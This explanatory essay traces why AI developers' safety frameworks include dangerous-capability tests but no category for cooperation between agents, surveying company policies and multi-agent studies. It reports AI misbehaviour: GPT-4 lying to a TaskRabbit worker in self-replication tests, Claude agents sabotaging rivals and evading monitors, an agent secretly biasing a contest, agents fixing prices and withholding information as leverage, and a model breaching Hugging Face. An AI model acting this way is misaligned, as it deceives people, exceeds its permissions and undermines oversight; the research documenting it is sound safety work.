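# Why AI developers' safety frameworks test for dangerous capabilities but not for cooperation

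## What the two kinds of evaluation measure, and what counts as adoption

Companies that build large AI models run evaluations (tests that follow a set procedure) on them before release and often afterwards. Many of these measure usefulness, such as skill at programming. Others test for danger, and since 2023 the leading developers have tied one group of danger tests to written company policies. If a model is good enough at helping a novice work towards a biological weapon, for example, the policy calls for stronger protections. Over the same years, researchers have published tests of how AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision) deal with one another, including whether they share a resource, keep a bargain, fight or form a cartel. Developers run some of these tests too, but their policies attach no comparable consequences to the results.

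A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. The standard example is the uplift trial in biology, in which people with little relevant training attempt a task related to making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the tools they would otherwise have. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. Anthropic ran such trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

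A cooperation evaluation tests how AI agents behave towards other agents or people whose goals partly differ from theirs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told them to move a piece of server software from Python to another programming language, each to a different one. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours as the agents ran into each other's work. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the dispute ended: by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; by truce; or not at all. Because the test looks for sabotage and unresolved disputes, it belongs to the branch of cooperation testing called conflict evaluation, which also covers escalation and threats.

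The biology trial presupposes a person with bad intentions, but the software test involves no malicious user. Three users could each have made an ordinary request and the agents would still have collided. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) makes the general point that agents that serve their owners perfectly can still clash, because the owners want different things.

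### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is its tendency to do one thing rather than another. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, illustrates the difference in its essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* with the example of a model that is good at deceiving but rarely does it.

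In a capability test, testers try to get the model's best performance, because they want to find out what a determined person could get from it. Someone with bad intentions will rephrase refused requests, connect the model to other software and keep trying. Testers have to work just as hard to draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation, and they most want to avoid underestimating the model. METR compared twelve company policies and found a commitment to full elicitation in seven. One clean success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better elicitation might have succeeded. The result is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

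The same effort would invalidate a propensity test. If Anthropic's researchers had told the Claude agents to sabotage one another, they would have learned that the agents can write malware, but very little about how often the agents quarrel without being told to. They wanted to measure typical behaviour, which is a rate, in this case the number of episodes out of 120 in which a quarrel broke out in one setting, under one set of instructions. The rate may differ in another setting, and it can also vary a good deal within the same one. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran 79 simulations of a small town populated by AI agents and concluded that such studies need several runs per condition, because the results differed so much between runs under identical rules.

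The distinction between capabilities and propensities does not cleanly separate dangerous-capability tests from cooperation tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists properties of both sorts as relevant to cooperation. For example, making effective threats requires a capability, while keeping a commitment to one's own disadvantage reflects a propensity. The two can also be hard to tell apart in test results, since an agent too inept to pursue its own goal may look cooperative. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also considers propensities. It covers the risk that AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets might commit sabotage, and the evidence Anthropic would count towards safety includes evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. So the fact that cooperation tests often measure propensities cannot by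 itself explain why that policy leaves them out.

### Mixed motives

Cooperation becomes difficult in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
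|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. If both defect, each gets 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Their interests agree on that preference but conflict when only one defects, because the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

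*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents fail even though they have the same goal. For example, two self-driving cars both try to let an ambulance through, but one pulls over to the right, following the American convention, and the other pulls left, following an Indian convention. In a small simulation of this case, the cars failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 trials.

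They define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the table, only mutual defection falls short, because both agents would gain by moving to 3 apiece. The definition includes outcomes that would not ordinarily be called fights, such as agents fishing a shared lake until the stock collapses. It excludes the outcome in which A defects against a cooperating B. B gets nothing, but the outcome is on the frontier because no other cell helps B without making A worse off. An evaluation of conflict in the ordinary sense would still record any threats or sabotage A used to reach that outcome.

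Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. Suppose A and B are shops, and read "cooperate" as keeping prices high and "defect" as undercutting. The shops now do best together at 3 apiece, but their customers, who do not appear in the table, pay higher prices. Anthropic set up a pricing game of this type with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. Once the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Cooperation is therefore harmful in this market, although it was beneficial in the lake example, so a higher score on a cooperation evaluation is not always safer. Collusion can also undermine safety work, because several methods for keeping AI systems in check rely on one system to criticise or monitor another, and they fail if the two work together.

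Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become better at communicating and at predicting each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' objectives and may have worse outcomes when the agents are more capable.

### Frameworks, system cards and levels of adoption

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about the results. Anthropic adopted the earliest in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. In most frameworks, the developer describes a route from an AI system to a specific severe harm, called a threat model. It uses the threat model to set a threshold, a level of capability or risk fixed in advance, and then runs evaluations to see whether a model is near that level. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology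 and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will not release such a model until it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The other three companies name risks without tying them to a threshold.

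A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving the model's test results. It describes one model at one moment. A developer can add a test to a system card without promising to repeat it for the next model or to act on the result. Anthropic now also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its relevant models and their protections, and give its judgement of how large the remaining risk is.

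These documents make it possible to say how far a type of test has travelled inside a company.

| Level of adoption | What the developer has done | What a bad result requires |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Released a paper or post about the test | Nothing |
| Result in a system card | Reported how a particular model did | Nothing beyond the disclosure |
| Category in a framework | Named the risk as one that it assesses under its policy | An assessment of the risk |
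| Threshold with required safeguards | Fixed a level in advance and tied protections to it | The protections attached to that level |

A risk counts as adopted once the frameworks include it as a category, with or without a threshold. By this measure, they have not adopted cooperation. None of the threat models that METR listed for the twelve companies is about cooperation or conflict between agents. The four thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy don't cover it either. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research. Anthropic's experiment with the three programming agents is published research, not part of its framework. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson could name only two examples of multi-agent testing in system cards: some basic capability tests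 in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which would like to see more such testing, but readers can check the count against the cards.

Collusion does come up, though not as a category. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses the limited opportunity for collusion as one point in its argument that Claude could not have undermined the tests of its own alignment. Collusion matters there as a way for a model to escape scrutiny. The harm that colluding agents might do to customers or competitors is a separate subject and has no category of its own.

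### Evidence about causes

No developer appears to have said publicly why its framework has no category for cooperation. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that multi-agent risks were generally neglected because few groups of advanced agents were in use and the safety of even a single agent was an unsolved problem. Some contributors to their report worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but it carries a notice that they do not necessarily speak for their employers. Any explanation of why companies adopted one kind of test and not the other is therefore an inference.

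The most direct evidence is what developers say about how they choose which risks to cover. Google DeepMind, in the passages that METR quotes, identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. On one reading, this rule seems a poor fit for risks that arise only when several companies' models interact, though DeepMind has not said so. Anthropic requires its risk reports to state the criteria by which it chooses threat models. In February it said it had made sabotage by AI systems a priority because the potential harm was close to that of the worst risks it considers, and was at least plausible once models could work at the level of its own research scientists. It added that work on sabotage would provide early experience with problems it expects to face later. An advocate of conflict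 evaluations could make nearly the same argument about early experience, but would find it harder to argue that the potential harm is as large.

Dates are more limited evidence, useful mostly for ruling out explanations. The July version of Anthropic's policy took effect five weeks before the company published its experiments on agents with incompatible goals, so the policy's omission of conflict isn't evidence that Anthropic considered the published findings and rejected them.

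If two risks share a supposed defect and a developer includes only one of them, the defect alone cannot explain why the other was left out. Developers test extensively for cyberattack capabilities, and an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, according to METR, covered cyber operations. Yet Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, found it odd that the company had left cyber risk out of its core threat models, and took the argument to be that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. If Mowshowitz is right about the reason, a risk can have many established tests and still be left out because it is not considered severe enough. Better cooperation tests alone would not remove that obstacle.

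## How dangerous-capability evaluations became company policy

No AI company had a safety framework in early 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting outsiders look for severe dangers in unreleased models. OpenAI had begun recruiting experts for this in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, describes what the experts tried.

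One group of testers, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help by making money, copying itself to other servers and avoiding shutdown. ARC gave the model a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, then set it tasks that an escape might involve. These included tricking a particular person with a phishing attack, setting up a language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the old one. Another task was to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

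ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. As with any failed capability test, better elicitation might have changed the result. ARC could not train the model further on the tasks and never had access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI therefore called the assessment preliminary.

The card also describes two dangers that involve several AI systems or several users of one. OpenAI mentioned algorithmic collusion and warned that if many banks relied on GPT-4 to assess economic risks, their decisions could become correlated and endanger the financial system. It recommended testing powerful models in context for harmful feedback loops between systems. It reported no test of either danger, but the same part of the card describes how a tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia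 drug. OpenAI's experts came from fields including biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and economics, and the company conceded that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

### A proposal for company policies

In February 2023, shortly before GPT-4's release, Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published that May, proposed testing models for nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, acquiring weapons, deceiving people, building AI systems and self-replication, which ARC had tested for in both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Its 21 authors included ten people from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI, including Leung, one from Anthropic, and Paul Christiano of ARC. The paper used "extreme"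 to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable social and political disruption.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) advised developers to write internal policies for running dangerous-capability tests, reporting the results and responding to them. A worrying result could justify delaying a training run, pausing a current one or holding back a release. This went further than the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI reported what testers had found but didn't say in advance what it would do about a bad result.

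Shevlane and colleagues did consider how AI systems might interact with each other. They wanted alignment evaluations, their term for tests of a model's propensities, to check whether a model could be induced to collude with other AI systems against human interests. They also noted that developers cannot fully foresee how a model will behave in a changing environment with many agents, and recommended watching for problems after release and designing new tests in response. But they left "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with larger social, political and economic forces, out of scope. They judged that testing a model reveals less about harms with so many causes outside it.

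That is probably the closest that people at the leading companies came in 2023 to giving a reason for leaving cooperation out, although they were setting the scope of a paper, not a company's policy. The reason applies better to some cases than to others. A test of one model could easily miss a price-fixing ring among agents from several companies, because the ring depends on the market, the other agents and the instructions their owners give them. A fight between three copies of one model over a piece of software is much easier to study, because the developer can stage the whole fight, as Anthropic did in 2026.

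ARC's evaluations team turned the general advice into a template. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September under the team's old name of ARC Evals, asks developers to specify what level of capability they can handle safely with their present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. A good policy would have five parts:

- limits, meaning the observations about dangerous capabilities that would show it was unsafe to continue
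- the protections needed to contain the risk
- evaluations that catch early signs of danger
- a response, including a pause if protections cannot keep up
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer is keeping its word.

METR gave two examples. The first was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to keep users from getting that help and keep thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer could not control the model's use, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to protect them as well as it could and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security improved. The second example was a model capable of the self-replication that ARC had been testing for, which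 would also require very strong security. Neither example concerns how AI systems with different goals or owners treat each other.

METR hoped that people who expected catastrophe and people who thought the worry premature could both accept a rule under which a developer stops if tests find a dangerous capability and carries on if they do not. METR admitted that the tests might not be good enough for this, since the science was new and they could raise false alarms or miss real dangers. The rule also requires people to agree on what counts as a bad result. They can agree more easily about help with a biological weapon than about cooperation, which is harmful only in some settings.

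### The first three frameworks

Anthropic published its policy slightly before METR published the template. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, which defined four AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic did not necessarily come up with the idea alone. METR had been consulting "several parties" about such policies, and a footnote to that phrase cites statements on responsible scaling by a California state senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic. METR credited Christiano with much of the template's intellectual content. In its later comparison of company policies, METR says it introduced the concept and dates the first pilot to September 2023.

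OpenAI announced its Preparedness team before it had a framework. In an update for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in autumn 2023, the company said the team would do the research and monitoring behind a coming policy. It published that policy, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), on 18 December. OpenAI (2023) called the framework a living document describing how the company would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. The Preparedness team was to both run the evaluations and maintain the document.

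Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of the framework, the one METR compared, groups them under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has a lower tier of "Research Categories" for areas that did not qualify for tracking but where OpenAI thought work should start. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI gives two reasons for putting a capability in this tier: either measuring it rigorously requires more research, or it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks.

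Collusion appears in this lower tier, under the research category "Undermining Safeguards". The category covers a model's ability and propensity to defeat the protections placed on it, and OpenAI's examples include "colluding with oversight models", the AI systems that check other AI systems. No framework in METR's comparison comes closer to a cooperation category. This category is still narrow, like Anthropic's treatment of collusion in its February 2026 risk report, because the harm it covers is the loss of a safeguard.

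### Twelve companies, no category for cooperation

METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By December 2025 there were twelve, after sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. The table summarizes the threat models METR found in each policy, and the last column shows whether the policy has capability thresholds.

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other threat models | Thresholds |
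|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation, misalignment | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Autonomous replication | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other advanced autonomy | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes |
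| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of control | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | Manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | Loss of control | No |
| Cohere | No | Malware only | No | Child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code | No |

Eleven of the twelve companies list biological or chemical weapons; ten list cyberattacks in general, not only malware; and six list automated AI research. None lists conflict or cooperation between AI systems.

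A "yes" in the table can mean different things. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, and said it did not yet know where to set the threshold or what safeguards should follow. Naver mentions biochemical weapons only as an example of misuse. Meta does not treat automated research as a separate threat model, but considers it when testing for other dangers because it could increase a model's other abilities.

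The comparison is also a year old. Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR used, again without a threshold for cooperation.

### Who carried the idea

Anthropic published its policy only six months after the GPT-4 card, and OpenAI published its own three months later. One likely reason for the speed is that the people who built the tests already worked at the companies or closely with them. ARC had access to GPT-4 and Claude before release. Christiano co-wrote a paper with staff from three leading developers in May and contributed much of the thinking behind METR's September template. Leung helped run the February workshop while working at OpenAI. OpenAI has acknowledged some of this influence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy written to meet new legal requirements, says that the company's approach draws on METR's proposal.

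The availability of tests only partly explains why dangerous capabilities got into the frameworks. Self-replication had a test before any framework existed, and METR used it as one of its two worked examples. But by the end of 2025, METR listed autonomous replication by name as a threat model for only one of the twelve companies, Magic, and OpenAI had put it among its research categories. In contrast, six companies list automated AI research. Shevlane and colleagues had named it as a dangerous capability, but the early tests they described were for self-replication, cyber operations, buying chemicals and manipulating people.

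Companies also sometimes named a risk before they had a test for it. Magic, which develops coding models, named four threat models in its policy and promised to develop detailed evaluations for them before releasing frontier models. The early evaluators may therefore have mattered more for showing that a company could let outsiders test an unreleased model, and for offering a format in which a test result leads to an action, than for the particular tests they supplied.

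Cooperation researchers do not appear to have played a similar part in 2023. The GPT-4 system card mentioned collusion but included no test for it, and METR's template had no example about it. Hammond and colleagues published their report on multi-agent risks in 2025, after the three leading developers had written their first frameworks. By then, adding a category meant persuading a company to change an existing document.

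It is hard to tell how much the evaluators' closeness to the companies explains why the frameworks test for dangerous capabilities but not for cooperation. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues were explicitly looking for harm on an extreme scale, and METR picked examples in which one model could contribute to a catastrophe. They might have left out cooperation anyway because the harm involved seemed less severe. In that case, their closeness to the companies would explain how quickly their concerns became policy, but not why those concerns didn't include cooperation.

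### OpenAI's revision in 2026

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The framework sorts severe risks, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage, into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has no category for multi-agent risk. At the time, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

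Within three months OpenAI had decided that the older document needed changing too. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause lasted two weeks for the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

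OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputed the report, saying that the team remained.

In its August statement, OpenAI said it wants the new text to bring together monitoring, alignment and security, and to apply them during training as well as after release. The monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These plans concern how to guard a model, and OpenAI did not mention multi-agent risk. It did say it expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, collusion between a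 model and the systems guarding it will become more pressing, and OpenAI already has a research category for it. Covering conflict between agents that serve different users would need a separate argument.

OpenAI kept using the existing framework in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) judged that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. A further account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on 18 November. There was still no sign of a new Preparedness Framework in early December 2026, so it remains unknown whether the revised text will name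 multi-agent risk.

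## What cooperation evaluations have found and how far developers use them

Researchers were testing cooperation between computer programs decades before any AI company had a safety framework. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) begins its history of the field with tournaments from 1980, in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. A very simple program, tit-for-tat, did well. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

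Cooperation became a topic in AI safety around 2020. In 2020, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how AI could cause large-scale suffering, published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on how powerful AI systems could avoid conflicts that leave both sides worse off. Such conflicts can break out when neither side can make a promise the other will believe, or when each knows its own strength and has a reason to exaggerate it. That December, Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They named four things that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments and having institutions.

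The following year, DeepMind released Melting Pot, a set of tests that Joel Leibo and colleagues described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). It puts trained agents among unfamiliar ones in more than 80 scenarios, some of which involve sharing resources or returning favours. These agents were small programs trained for particular games, so their scores were weak evidence of how a chatbot would behave. A language model, by contrast, can play any game described to it in words.

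Alan Chan, Maxime Riché and Clifton tried this in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, published in March 2023, the same month as the GPT-4 system card. They had paid workers and a language model write short scenarios whose payoffs matched those of particular games, then gave the scenarios to GPT-3 and another model. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones tended to choose options that looked more cooperative. But the researchers judged many of the scenarios mediocre, whether people or the model had written them.

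So a cooperation test for language models existed six months before the first safety framework. The two research communities also overlapped. Dafoe, who had led the work on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, was the last author of the May 2023 paper in which Shevlane and colleagues proposed that companies test for dangerous capabilities. A lack of contact with cooperation researchers is therefore unlikely to explain why Google DeepMind's framework, at least, leaves cooperation out.

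*Cooperate or Collapse* (Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish. Each month they decide how much to take, and then they talk. The remaining fish reproduce, but if the agents take too many, the stock collapses and the run ends. Even the best model kept the stock alive in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

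Other researchers tested for escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (January 2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country, with options ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models often chose much as the experts did, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably.

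### Changing the rules of the game

Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games to study which rules would lead selfish agents to cooperate. In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay for something that benefits all of them. In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense, so each has a reason to undercut the other by a dollar until both reach $2.

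The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points and had them play in every combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

When the models played each game only once, the newer ones defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but usually did not contribute in the public goods game. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than others, but here the models without reasoning defected too. The models were told to maximise points, and defecting is the better choice for a selfish player in a game played once, so the result partly measures how well they followed that instruction.

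The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation advantageous. In the table below, 0 is what players get on average if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates fully. The last column gives the score after simulated selection, in which models that earn more points become more common.

| Rule | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
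| Repetition | The same agents play for an unknown number of rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | Agents change partners and see each new partner's recent games | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | Agents also see the recent games of their partner's past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
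| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under the repetition rule, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If the agent always cooperates, it can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. If it always defects, it gets 3 points in the first round and can expect 4 more from later rounds, for a total of 7, so a selfish agent should cooperate with this partner.

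Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the four types of rule can make full cooperation stable, meaning that no agent gains by abandoning it alone. Repetition and reputation do so only if the game is likely enough to continue. But everyone defecting is also stable under the same rules, so the proof does not show which outcome real models will reach. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts worked well because they state the changed incentives openly, while a reputation system requires an agent to interpret a partner's history. The models did this badly, cooperating less in the reputation games with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde also notes that the study tested only one or two versions of each rule, and that other versions could rank differently.

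The average also doesn't show which models benefit. Contracts move points between players, so one model can earn more than it would have under full cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as sometimes "overly nice", scored 0.56.

These findings are more immediately useful to the operators of marketplaces where agents meet than to the companies that train the agents. A developer can train its model to propose sensible contracts, but it cannot make someone else's marketplace enforce them. Tewolde proposes that designers of such rules publish "mechanism cards", based on the cards AI companies publish with their models, to report how a rule performed and how it failed.

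### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model played a 20-round game. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who had each piece. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue. The agents' stated goals therefore did not conflict, although each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks.

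A simple script completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested, completed 79 per cent as many. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many, while o3-mini, a weaker model, completed 50 per cent. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's score and its general capability, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

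Agents could score low because they withheld information or because they played badly. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. The agents mainly had to decide whether to answer requests when software sent them all, and only had to ask for the right things and submit their work when software answered every request. The table gives the results for five models as percentages of the script's score.

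| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini was bad at the game, but o3 played almost perfectly when it could count on answers, so o3's low score in the ordinary game came largely from agents failing to help each other. Its private notes support this explanation. In 39 per cent of them, o3 described withholding information or using it as leverage, and one agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote anything like this. The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game but did much worse once the requests were automatic, so the automation may have changed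 its behaviour as well as measuring it.

Small changes had large effects on o3's output. When the researchers paid agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output almost tripled, to about half the script's score. Giving it exact step-by-step instructions raised its output by 83 per cent. A developer reporting a single figure for how cooperative o3 is would have to choose which of these conditions to use.

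### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic staged a dispute between three copies of Claude, assigning each a different programming language for the same software. It did not tell the agents to be selfish or to cooperate. It based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

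The models differed much more in how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Agents that made a truce often apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers stopped following their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason.

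The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic counted these as truces because it sorted episodes by how they ended. Counting every episode that included a lockout would have made the models look worse, and would arguably have been more relevant to a user whose agent had lost access to its work. Anthropic concluded that the Mythos models were not strictly better at resolving conflict, and that more capable models can use force sooner.

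Newer models were better at reaching a settlement in Anthropic's test, did worse in CoopEval's one-off games, and were neither consistently better nor worse in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game. The instructions may account for much of the difference. CoopEval told the models to look after themselves, Yadav and colleagues told them to help the group, and Anthropic gave them conflicting jobs without mentioning other agents. None of the three studies supports a general rule that cooperation rises or falls as models become more capable.

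In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents colluded even after the researchers removed the private channel and every other direct means of communication. The agents watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. This kind of collusion would be harder for a regulator to police because there are no messages to find.

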